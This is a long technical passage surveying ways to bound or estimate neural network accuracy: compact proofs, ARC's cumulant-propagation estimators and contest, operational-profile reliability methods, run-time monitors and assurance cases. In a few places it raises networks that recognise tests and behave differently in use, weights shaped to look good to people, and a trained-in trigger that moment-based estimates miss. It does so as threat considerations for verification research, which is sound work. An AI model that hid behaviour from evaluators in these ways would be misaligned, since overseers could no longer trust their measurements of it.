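Gross and colleagues also use the proofs to measure how much of a network someone understands. Their measure, the unexplained dimensionality, is how many numbers a proof still has to look up or calculate if its assumptions about the network's structure are right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 16,777,216 inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, close to the 12,800 entries in the five tables, and the sub-cubic proofs need 2¹² or 2¹³.

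Across strategies, proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds, but they are also shorter and leave out more of the network. Among proofs of the same kind, a more accurate account tends to give a better bound, though the relationship is loose. For example, some strategies assume that each entry in the attention table is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. For one of these strategies, how closely a network fits this pattern accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound, and for longer inputs the figure is between 22% and 42%.

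A proof can also reveal something about the network. When the researchers replaced every row of the direct path table with the average row, the bound hardly changed. They concluded that the direct path depends little on the last integer.

### Why small errors become large

The main obstacle is the part of a network that no account explains. The attention table is very close to a simple pattern. Any table is a sum of simple tables, each made by multiplying row numbers by column numbers, and a singular value measures the strength of each simple table. In the 151 networks, the largest singular value of the attention table averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so keeping only the strongest simple table introduces little error.

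But the attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each of them before multiplying, which leaves a small error each time. The program has no account of how these errors combine, so its bound must cover the worst case, in which they reinforce one another at every step. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

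A rough calculation shows why the worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose a sum has 32 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. A typical total is about 0.1 × √32 = 0.57 in size, but the worst case is 3.2, or 5.7 times as large. Multiplying four matrices with an inner dimension of 32 involves three such rounds of addition, so if the errors have random signs, the worst case is about 5.7³, or 180 times the typical error. Each further multiplication increases this ratio.

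Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but a shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues speculate that, in many networks, there may be no short reason why the errors cancel. If so, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem. As one alternative, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with average-case estimates.

As with region proofs, rounding leaves a smaller gap, because Q is an argument about exact real numbers. A complete proof needs one limit on the rounding error in C and another on the effect of rounding on the network's accuracy, and b falls by their sum. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to supply these limits but leave this to later work.

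### Other tasks and larger networks

Wu and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, such as finding the one shuffle of a pack of cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Two earlier teams had published contradictory accounts of how networks do this. Such a dispute is hard to settle by inspection because both accounts may look plausible, but researchers can turn each account into a proof and compare the bounds. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed account gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Yip and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their networks include a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a type of layer made of simple units, which the four-integer network lacks.

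Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other ways to explain networks. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards accounts that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi also co-wrote the study of group operations, so the assessment isn't independent. The two authors acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger networks. One difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit responds to a mixture of them.

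Another approach is to change the network so that it is easier to prove accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and others, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, which presents this as a step towards larger compact proofs. If further training removed unexplained parts of the network, the proof would have to assume the worst case for less of it. However, the proof would apply only to the altered network, which engineers would have to retest.

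The proofs for the four-integer network also needed a person to study the network and design each strategy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the values in every layer of the original network as a combination of features from one shared list, with only a few features active at a time. With this method, the same proof procedure would work for any network that has a crosscoder.

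The proof follows the error from layer to layer. Let εₗ be a limit on the distance between the real values in layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + dₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference, and dₗ limits the new error that arises in that layer. At the end, the network's loss is at most the final error plus the distance between the last reconstruction and the correct output. Errors compound here too. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 25.5 after eight.

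Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. A ReLU unit's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each, so the proof can't simply treat features one at a time. The researchers keep only the feature with the largest effect on each unit and count the others as error. They tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model of about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the feature with the largest effect on a unit accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the features' effects on that unit.

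The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features. The largest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. In a separate experiment on one layer, they deleted all but the largest feature at each unit. With an ordinary crosscoder, this kept 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty.

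Even with these improvements, the errors for the full model are too large to give a useful bound, though the researchers describe the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous. They worked out an explicit interaction formula only for the MLP layers, and their treatment of attention is preliminary. The proof would also cover only the model's loss on its training data. Running the model on those data gives the exact loss, so a shorter proof would mainly be useful for showing how well the crosscoder explains the model.

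### What the method needs from experts

The four-integer proofs depend on the formula for h at every stage. Under the formula, all inputs with the same largest number have the same right answer, so the program can treat them together. A mixed input also has the same right answer as the pure sequences that replace it. Otherwise, success on the pure sequences would prove nothing about the mixed input. The explicit distribution D is just as important, because the program needs the number of inputs that each successful case represents. A non-uniform distribution would work only if someone could calculate the probability of each group.

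Neither h nor D is available for handwritten digits. With a complete account of how a digit network works, engineers could perhaps prove that it returns "7" for every image with a certain combination of strokes. As with activation patterns, only experts could judge whether all those images are 7s. The engineers also couldn't calculate what share of the digits in the mail those images make up.

Engineers could replace D with a finite collection of labelled images, for which h is known. But they could then measure the network's exact accuracy by running it on every image, which takes little time for 10,000 images. A compact proof could guarantee at most that accuracy, and neither method would establish the network's accuracy on images outside the collection.

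An account of the network can still help if it leads to a simpler program g that people can read. Gross and colleagues describe their general method as bounding the difference between a network's actual behaviour and its supposed behaviour. For a classifier, the disagreement with experts satisfies

Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)) ≤ Pr(f(x) ≠ g(x)) + Pr(g(x) ≠ h(x)).

A proof could bound the first term on the right without any expert answers, although it would still need an explicit D. The second term is the simpler program's error rate, and measuring it for digits requires people's answers.

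## Estimating behaviour from the weights without sampling outputs

Compact proofs lose much of their accuracy because they must assume that small errors reinforce one another. An estimate can instead assume that the errors mostly cancel, unless someone knows a reason they wouldn't. The Alignment Research Center has a research programme based on this idea, which aims to calculate a network's average output, or the probability of a rare bad output, from the weights and a description of the inputs.

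The result is an estimate rather than a proof because it rests on heuristic assumptions, such as treating two events as independent when nobody knows of a connection between them. It can be badly wrong without any warning.

The centre set out the programme in *Competing with sampling* (2025). One of the paper's examples is a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one case by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. However, this saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always held together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

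### What "mechanistic" means

The centre calls its methods mechanistic but has no precise definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the usual working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as the whole. If two units rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, someone using a mechanistic method may not conclude from this that the units do so on other inputs.

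Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a rough argument from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ. It would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, because the samples give no structural reason to change it.

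If the network always returns 1, sampling gives the right estimate, and the mechanistic estimate is almost completely wrong until someone explains the network's behaviour. Excluding sampled outputs makes more sense for a network that might recognise tests and behave differently in use. For a classifier that receives random inputs from D, sampled results are good evidence about the average, and an engineer would have no reason to ignore them.

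### The average output of one unit

Let z be a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ReLU(z) is an integral with an exact answer:

E[max(0, z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Sampling estimates the same number less precisely. The standard deviation of ReLU(z) is √(1/2 − 1/(2π)), or about 0.584, so the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.584/100, or about 0.006. Reducing the standard error to one millionth would take about 340 billion samples.

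There is also an exact formula when z has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

E[max(0, z)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If a network's inputs are normal, so is the sum that reaches each unit in its first layer, and the formula gives those units' averages exactly. The heuristic assumptions begin with the second layer.

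### From one layer to the next

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. Two first-layer units compute a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer unit computes max(0, a − b). Each of a and b has variance 0.341, so a − b has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat a − b as normal, the formula gives an average output of 0.329.

The true average is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error comes from treating a − b as normal, when it is exactly 0 if x₁ and x₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

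The assumption works much better in a wide layer, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal. If the second-layer unit adds up 100 independent differences of this kind, scaled to keep the variance at 0.682, the estimate is only about 0.05% too high.

Cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution, can correct part of the remaining error. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. The later cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so their values measure how far a distribution is from normal. In the example with a single difference, a correction based on the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which is closer to the true value of 0.282.

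Cumulant propagation passes these numbers through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe versions that track cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2, the algorithm starts from the means and covariances of the inputs and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies by the weights. If the values in one layer have means μ and covariances Σ, the sums that reach the next layer have means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where W is the table of weights. This step introduces no new error.
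2. It applies ReLU. The algorithm treats the sums as normal and calculates each unit's new mean and variance by exact formulas. For two different units, it multiplies their covariance by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on. If both sums have mean 0, the covariance falls to a quarter.

After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means.

The algorithm calculates variances separately because the shortcut it uses for covariances would be inaccurate for them. For a standard normal z, the shortcut would give ReLU(z) a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. Different units in a wide random network have small covariances, so the shortcut's error for covariances shrinks as the network gets wider, but its error for variances would not. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate variance calculation and a related correction, extra width no longer made the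 estimates more accurate.

Higher orders require much larger tables. A layer of 256 units has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants if we count every ordering, and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order table, which saves a factor proportional to the width when K is 3 or more.

### The result for wide random networks

The networks in the paper are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The input, the output and each hidden layer have n units. The researchers draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs. The researchers then average the squared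 error over many random networks.

Wu and colleagues prove their main theorem for networks with a fixed number of layers. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. They prove that their best algorithm takes only about n/ε² operations, provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². For wide enough networks, it is therefore faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

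The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect that further work could extend the theorem. It also bounds the error only on average over random networks. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of random networks have an error larger than 10ε, but the estimate doesn't show whether a given network is one of them.

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reference values. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.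 Quasi-Monte Carlo, which uses evenly spread sample inputs, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

These comparisons count operations, not running time. In the researchers' implementation, steps that hardly affect the count take up most of the running time. The researchers expect better programming would fix this.

### Estimating rare outputs

Sampling estimates the probabilities of rare events poorly. If an event has a small probability p, the standard error of an estimate from N samples is about √(p/N). Guessing zero gives an error of p, which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that this guess has a tiny squared error even though it takes no work and tells us nothing. Relative error is more informative, because it is always 100% for a guess of zero.

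A calculation from the weights can give a probability for an event that no sample contains. Suppose the sum reaching a unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the rare event is that this sum exceeds 3, which is five standard deviations above the mean. If the sum is normally distributed, the probability of the event is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 3.5 million samples.

Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the last of which returned 1 if its sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With K = 3, their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too small for that many samples to estimate. It beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

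The assumed shape of the distribution matters most in these cases. Suppose someone changes the network in the last example so that a pattern present in one input in 100,000 raises the sum to 4. The mean and standard deviation hardly change, so an estimate based on them stays near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is now about 10⁻⁵, more than 30 times the estimate. Independent random weights are very unlikely to contain such a trigger, but training could create one.

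### Depth, and a public contest

Errors also build up with depth, which doesn't happen with sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8, and doubling the width would divide it by 8. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

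In May 2026 the centre and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened a competition to find better estimation algorithms. Entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed amount of computation, using any method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the existing methods "break down as the depth grows" but predicts that the best possible algorithm will avoid sampling entirely.

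AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. For Phase 2, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, the organisers changed these to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive, so a win for those methods would partly reflect the change.

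*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' published write-ups, reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. One team reduced its error by 17.6% by using a calculation from the weights at layer 9 to correct its sampled averages. The same team also built a new cumulant method that had 77% less error than the K = 3 algorithm at 32 layers, but its error was still about eight times that of a well-spread sample. The survey's author wrote it with the help of a language model, and it covers only part of the field because most of the highest-scoring teams published nothing.

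### The matching sampling principle

The centre believes that mechanistic methods can do at least as well as sampling on every kind of network. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. A simple version says that for each network design there is an estimator with the following property. For any weights, there is an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, that allows the estimator to:

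- finish in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take;
- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average;
- be mechanistic.

In this version, π could contain the right answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, c, and requires a separate average for each value of c. The estimator's error must be small on average over random values of c, and π is usually too short to contain all the answers.

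The argument for the conjecture is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a program reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1, and a rough calculation gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the program reuse the same bits, so their results are correlated, and π could contain a description of this correlation. Another is that only ten of the bits matter and that, by chance, the program returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case π would contain a list of the ten bits, and the estimator could check every combination.

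This reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't prove the conjecture, which won't be a fully mathematical statement until "mechanistic" is defined. The evidence consists of particular cases. Besides wide random MLPs, the centre's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several problems with random structure, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula. The centre has much less to report on trained networks, which are the ones in use. In 2025 it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the layer after it is trained, but had not solved even that case. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because training can make the higher-order cumulants the largest.

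### Following the network through training

To find a suitable explanation, if one exists, the centre proposes building it up during training. A second program would track each change to the weights, record any new structure, and pass the record to the estimator. Under the "train and explain" version of the conjecture, this program would take about as long as training, so the total computing time would roughly double. The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, because only the estimator has to use it.

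Nobody has yet shown how to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without sampling outputs. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, the centre doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Cryptography raises another objection to any method that reads only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which would mean a program could be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The *Mike's-Eye View* accepts that analysing a network's weights could be hopeless in the worst case if they were disguised this way, but argues that an observer of the training process would see each piece of structure before it was hidden. This does not help an engineer who receives a finished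 network from a supplier without a trustworthy record of its training.

### Inputs known only through examples

The random-network result also relies on an exact formula for the input distribution, but for most tasks engineers have only a collection of sample inputs. The centre suggests fitting a distribution to these inputs, then calculating the network's average output over it. For example, if the inputs are normal with a known variance and an unknown mean, the engineer would estimate the mean from the samples. The error still shrinks with the number of samples at the same rate as in ordinary sampling, but it can be smaller.

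This approach samples the inputs but not the network's outputs. The *Mike's-Eye View* argues that this distinction matters because training may have shaped the weights to look good to people, whereas nothing has shaped natural data to deceive them. It adds that the centre has spent very little time on such problems.

A distribution fitted to handwritten digits could easily leave out an unusual way of writing 7, and the estimate would then miss the network's errors on those 7s. A normal distribution over 784 pixels would also produce many images that no one would recognise as handwriting.

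### Estimating disagreement with experts

Estimating how often a network is wrong takes more than its average output. The calculation must track a loss that is 1 when f(x) ≠ h(x) and 0 otherwise, alongside the network's scores, so h has to be available as a computable function. Wu and colleagues explain that the algorithm can easily add a loss depending only on the output, by treating it as one more activation function. A loss that also depends on the input, as disagreement with h does, may take more work.

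The four-integer task has such a function and an exact input distribution. The method for random MLPs still wouldn't apply directly, because the network is a trained transformer and its inputs are integers rather than normally distributed variables. An estimate would also be more useful for sequences too long to check by brute force.

For digits, where h has no formula, one option is to describe the images of each digit separately. If Pr(d) is the probability that the expert answer is d, then

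Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)) = Σ Pr(d) × Pr(f(x) ≠ d given that h(x) = d), summed over the ten digits.

The calculation then needs ten input distributions instead of a program for h. Wu and colleagues mention related 2022 work by Fischer and others, who trained small networks on tasks such as MNIST using separate cumulants for each class. But the ten distributions have to come from images that people have labelled, so any labelling errors carry over into the estimate. If the distribution for 7 includes shapes that readers would call 1, the estimate will count the correct label, 1, as a mistake.

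After replacing h with a simpler program g, as with compact proofs, people would still have to measure g's error rate. The centre's own plan has the same gap, because it needs a mathematically defined function that scores a system's behaviour, even if that function is too slow to use in practice. The *Mike's-Eye View* calls the search for such a function the most neglected part of the agenda.

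## Combining proofs, tests and abstention in one argument

To turn a proof about a network into a claim about expert agreement, engineers must add facts about people and about the inputs that occur in use.

### From a proved property to expert agreement

Let C be a set of inputs and g a simple rule that gives an answer for each of them, such as "always 1" or "the largest of the four integers". The argument for agreement has three premises:

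1. The network has property P on C, which means that f(x) = g(x) for every x in C.
2. Experts give the same answers as P throughout C, so h(x) = g(x) for every x in C.
3. The inputs in use all fall in C.

If all three hold, f(x) = g(x) = h(x) for every input in use, which is exact agreement. The covering argument has the same form, with C as the union of the certified regions and g(x) as the label proved for the region that contains x.

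In the four-integer task, we can prove every premise mathematically. The cubic proof certifies an average of 95.3% of the possible inputs. The formula for h shows that g is right on every input in the certified set C, and counting gives the exact share of inputs outside C. For digits, a verifier can still prove the premise about the network, but the premises about experts and inputs usually rest on samples and judgement.

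A weaker property can make expert agreement easier to defend. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) uses the requirement that a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Virginia law forbids following too closely, which drivers usually judge by a gap of two to four seconds. The requirement applies only at very short distances and doesn't demand braking, so a network that violates it also breaks the law, though one that meets it may still break the law in other ways.

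No formula for pixel values defines this region, so Mozumder and colleagues test the network instead of proving that it meets the requirement. They train an image generator to produce scenes that match the words of the requirement, and run the network on those scenes.

### When some inputs fall outside the region

Some inputs in use will nearly always fall outside C, and experts may sometimes reject g inside it. To allow for both, we can split the errors by where they occur:

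Pr(f ≠ h) = Pr(x outside C and f ≠ h) + Pr(x in C and f ≠ h).

Errors outside C can't be more probable than inputs outside C, so

Pr(f ≠ h) ≤ Pr(x outside C) + Pr(x in C and f ≠ h).

Suppose engineers know that 2% of inputs fall outside C. They draw 10,000 random inputs from C, experts label them, and the network makes no errors. The zero-failure bound then puts the error rate inside C below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Since C contains 98% of inputs, errors inside it affect at most 0.98 × 0.03%, or about 0.03%, of all inputs. Adding the 2% outside C gives a bound of about 2.03% on the total error.

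Nearly all of that bound comes from assuming that the network is wrong on every input outside C. If the classifier abstains there instead, it mislabels at most about 0.03% of inputs but sends 2% to people. In an office that handles ten million digits a day, people would read 200,000 of them, and at most about 2,900 would be mislabeled, compared with about 203,000 without abstention.

Engineers have to estimate the share of inputs outside C, but they don't need experts for this, because a program can check whether an input lies in a box or follows an activation pattern. If 20,000 of a million random unlabelled inputs fall outside C, the true share is below about 2.02% with 95% confidence. The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, so engineers who want 95% for the whole argument must calculate each limit at a slightly higher confidence level.

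The same 10,000 labels would give the same bound without a proof, since a sampled test can examine the network directly. But once engineers prove that f equals g throughout C, the labels test whether experts agree with g, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network and prove the same property on the same region, they can reuse the old labels. This works for regions defined without using the network. An activation pattern depends on the weights, so a retrained network needs a new pattern and a new sample.

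With the proof, engineers still need sampling, but now to find out whether experts accept g and how often inputs fall in C.

The digit patterns of Geng and colleagues show that abstention can leave many images for people to classify. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 7,839 follow one of the ten 99% patterns. A classifier that returned the pattern's digit for these and declined the rest would disagree with the recorded label on 24 images, or 0.24% of the total. It would send the other 21.6% to people.

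### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

Instead of using one large region, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into many small cells. They write the probability of a wrong label as

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate inside that cell. The letters "Op" stand for operational profile, the software engineers' name for the input distribution. Suppose three cells receive 70%, 20% and 10% of inputs and have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Then λ is 0.07% + 0.2% + 2% = 2.27%, while the unweighted average of the three error rates is about 7%.

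The method has four steps:

1. Measure the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that. Zhao and colleagues then assume that every cell has a single right answer.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ from the data by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at every data point and adds the bumps together.
3. Find the right answer for each cell. If the cell contains labelled points, use their label. If their labels conflict, count the whole cell as an error. If the cell is empty, run the network on random points inside it and take the most common answer.
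4. Run the network on random points in each cell to estimate λᵢ, and add up the results. The calculation of the uncertainty assumes that all the estimates are independent.

In the main example, from a Siemens Mobility challenge, each input is a point in a square. Points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The other two examples use synthetic points.

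| Data | Test error | Unweighted cell average | Estimate of λ | Stated 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

In all three point examples, the upper bound is below the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points follow the distribution in use, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, and an upper bound of 0.49% is hard to reconcile with a test error of 1.80%. A likely cause is how the method treats empty cells. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method takes that label as correct and counts no errors there.

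The stated bounds are also too low. They add 1.96 times the printed variance to the estimate, but the method's formula uses the square root of the variance. Correcting this gives bounds of about 0.88%, 1.56% and 0.80%, which are still well below the test error in the first two examples.

Images have far too many cells for the full method, so Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells and examined only the most common ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, this takes about 20 and 43 hours. They gave no upper bounds for the images because their method for measuring error rates inside the cells did not provide a variance.

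The remaining cells still need a value, and a cautious assessor can count every input in them as wrong. If the examined cells receive 99% of inputs, this adds one percentage point to the estimate. This is the same allowance as Pr(x outside C).

Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a verifier inside each cell, but in high dimensions this is nearly useless if the unproved part of the cell counts as error. A proved box 99% as wide as the cell fills 98% of it in two dimensions but only 0.04% in 784. If inputs are spread evenly over the cell, as the method assumes, λᵢ would be at least 99.96% in 784 dimensions.

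### Later work on inputs in use

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extend the method to larger problems. They take a random sample of the collected images, measure the error rate in a small region around each, and average the error rates, weighting each region by its estimated density.

This weighting may count common inputs twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected images already follow the distribution of inputs in use. Suppose 90% of the images show a common style of digit and 10% a rare one, and the common style is nine times as dense. Drawing images uniformly gives a ratio of 9 to 1 between the styles, and weighting by density raises it to 81 to 1. The rare style then has about 1.2% of the total weight instead of 10%, so errors on unusual inputs could go unnoticed.

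They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle, although the test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. For the ground vehicle, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.98 to 0.81. They concluded that adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs too much.

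Researchers have since applied the approach to language models, including in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) discusses an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Its expected score is 87.3% if 90% of a person's questions resemble the easier set, but 58.8% if only 10% do. The mixes in that evaluation were also illustrative, since nobody had measured what users ask.

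A change in use affects the argument about C in the same way. If the share of inputs outside C rises from 2% to 10%, the bound on wrong labels rises from 2.03% to 10.03% without abstention. With abstention, the bound stays near 0.03% as long as the mix of inputs inside C doesn't change. Engineers can also detect the rise from the extra refusals, without any new labels, but a change in the mix inside C doesn't cause extra refusals.

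### Checking each input as it arrives

To abstain outside C, the system needs a run-time check, or monitor, that accepts or rejects each input. With activation patterns, the monitor runs the network, records which units are on, and accepts the label only if they match a proved pattern. This adds little computation because the network has to run anyway.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest a similar use for regions defined by distance. A program first groups nearby data points that share a label. A verifier then finds a radius around the centre of each group within which the network's label can't change. The monitor would accept a new input if its distance from any centre is within that centre's radius.

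Other monitors try to predict mistakes directly. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared three of them:

- SelfChecker estimates, at each layer, which class of training inputs the new input most resembles. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it uses point to a different label from the network's answer.
- DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions on the input, and rejects inputs that violate too many of them.
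- Prophecy, the tool that Gopinath and colleagues built to find activation patterns, learns rules from inputs that the network labelled rightly and wrongly. At each layer, a decision tree uses the units' values to predict whether the answer is correct, and the layers vote.

Two of the study's four authors had also helped develop Prophecy. The network used in the study misclassified 1,955 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows what would happen if every rejected image went to a person.

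| Monitor | Images sent to people | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.6% |
| SelfChecker | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Prophecy | 2.8% | 18.2% |
| Prophecy, with equal numbers of right and wrong training examples | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepInfer, adapted for images | 54.3% | 10.1% |

SelfChecker caught 64% of the errors and rejected 3% of the correct answers. Its row is the most reliable because its counts of caught and missed errors add up to 1,955. The counts for Prophecy and DeepInfer don't add up to that number, which suggests that the study applied its definitions inconsistently. Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that DeepInfer performed best on average, but this inconsistency means their conclusion needs checking. They also had trouble reproducing earlier results, and had to modify DeepInfer to run on images and SelfChecker to run on tables of numbers.

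The lowest of these error rates is still hundreds of times the 0.03% in the worked example. Such monitors can reduce errors, but they come with no proof and work mainly on inputs that resemble the training data. A monitor that reads the network's units can also make the same mistakes as the network, for example by accepting a 7 that follows the pattern for 1.

A monitor is also a classifier, so its errors need to be measured too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so assessors have to simulate it to judge whether the intervention was necessary.

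The records must also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", a reader could not tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference to show that even a deliberately cautious treatment of such incomplete records can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

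### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Dong and colleagues note that these cases are compulsory in some industries, including nuclear energy in the UK, and use a format called claims, arguments and evidence. In this format, an argument from smaller claims supports a main claim, and engineers divide the smaller claims further until evidence supports each one directly.

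For the classifier that abstains outside C, the main claim might be that it mislabels at most 0.03% of inputs. The argument would be to split the errors into those inside C and those outside it. The evidence would include the verifier's proof, the 10,000 labelled inputs and a test that the classifier declines everything outside C. Side-claims would cover the assumptions, for example that the verifier is sound, the expert labels are correct and the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

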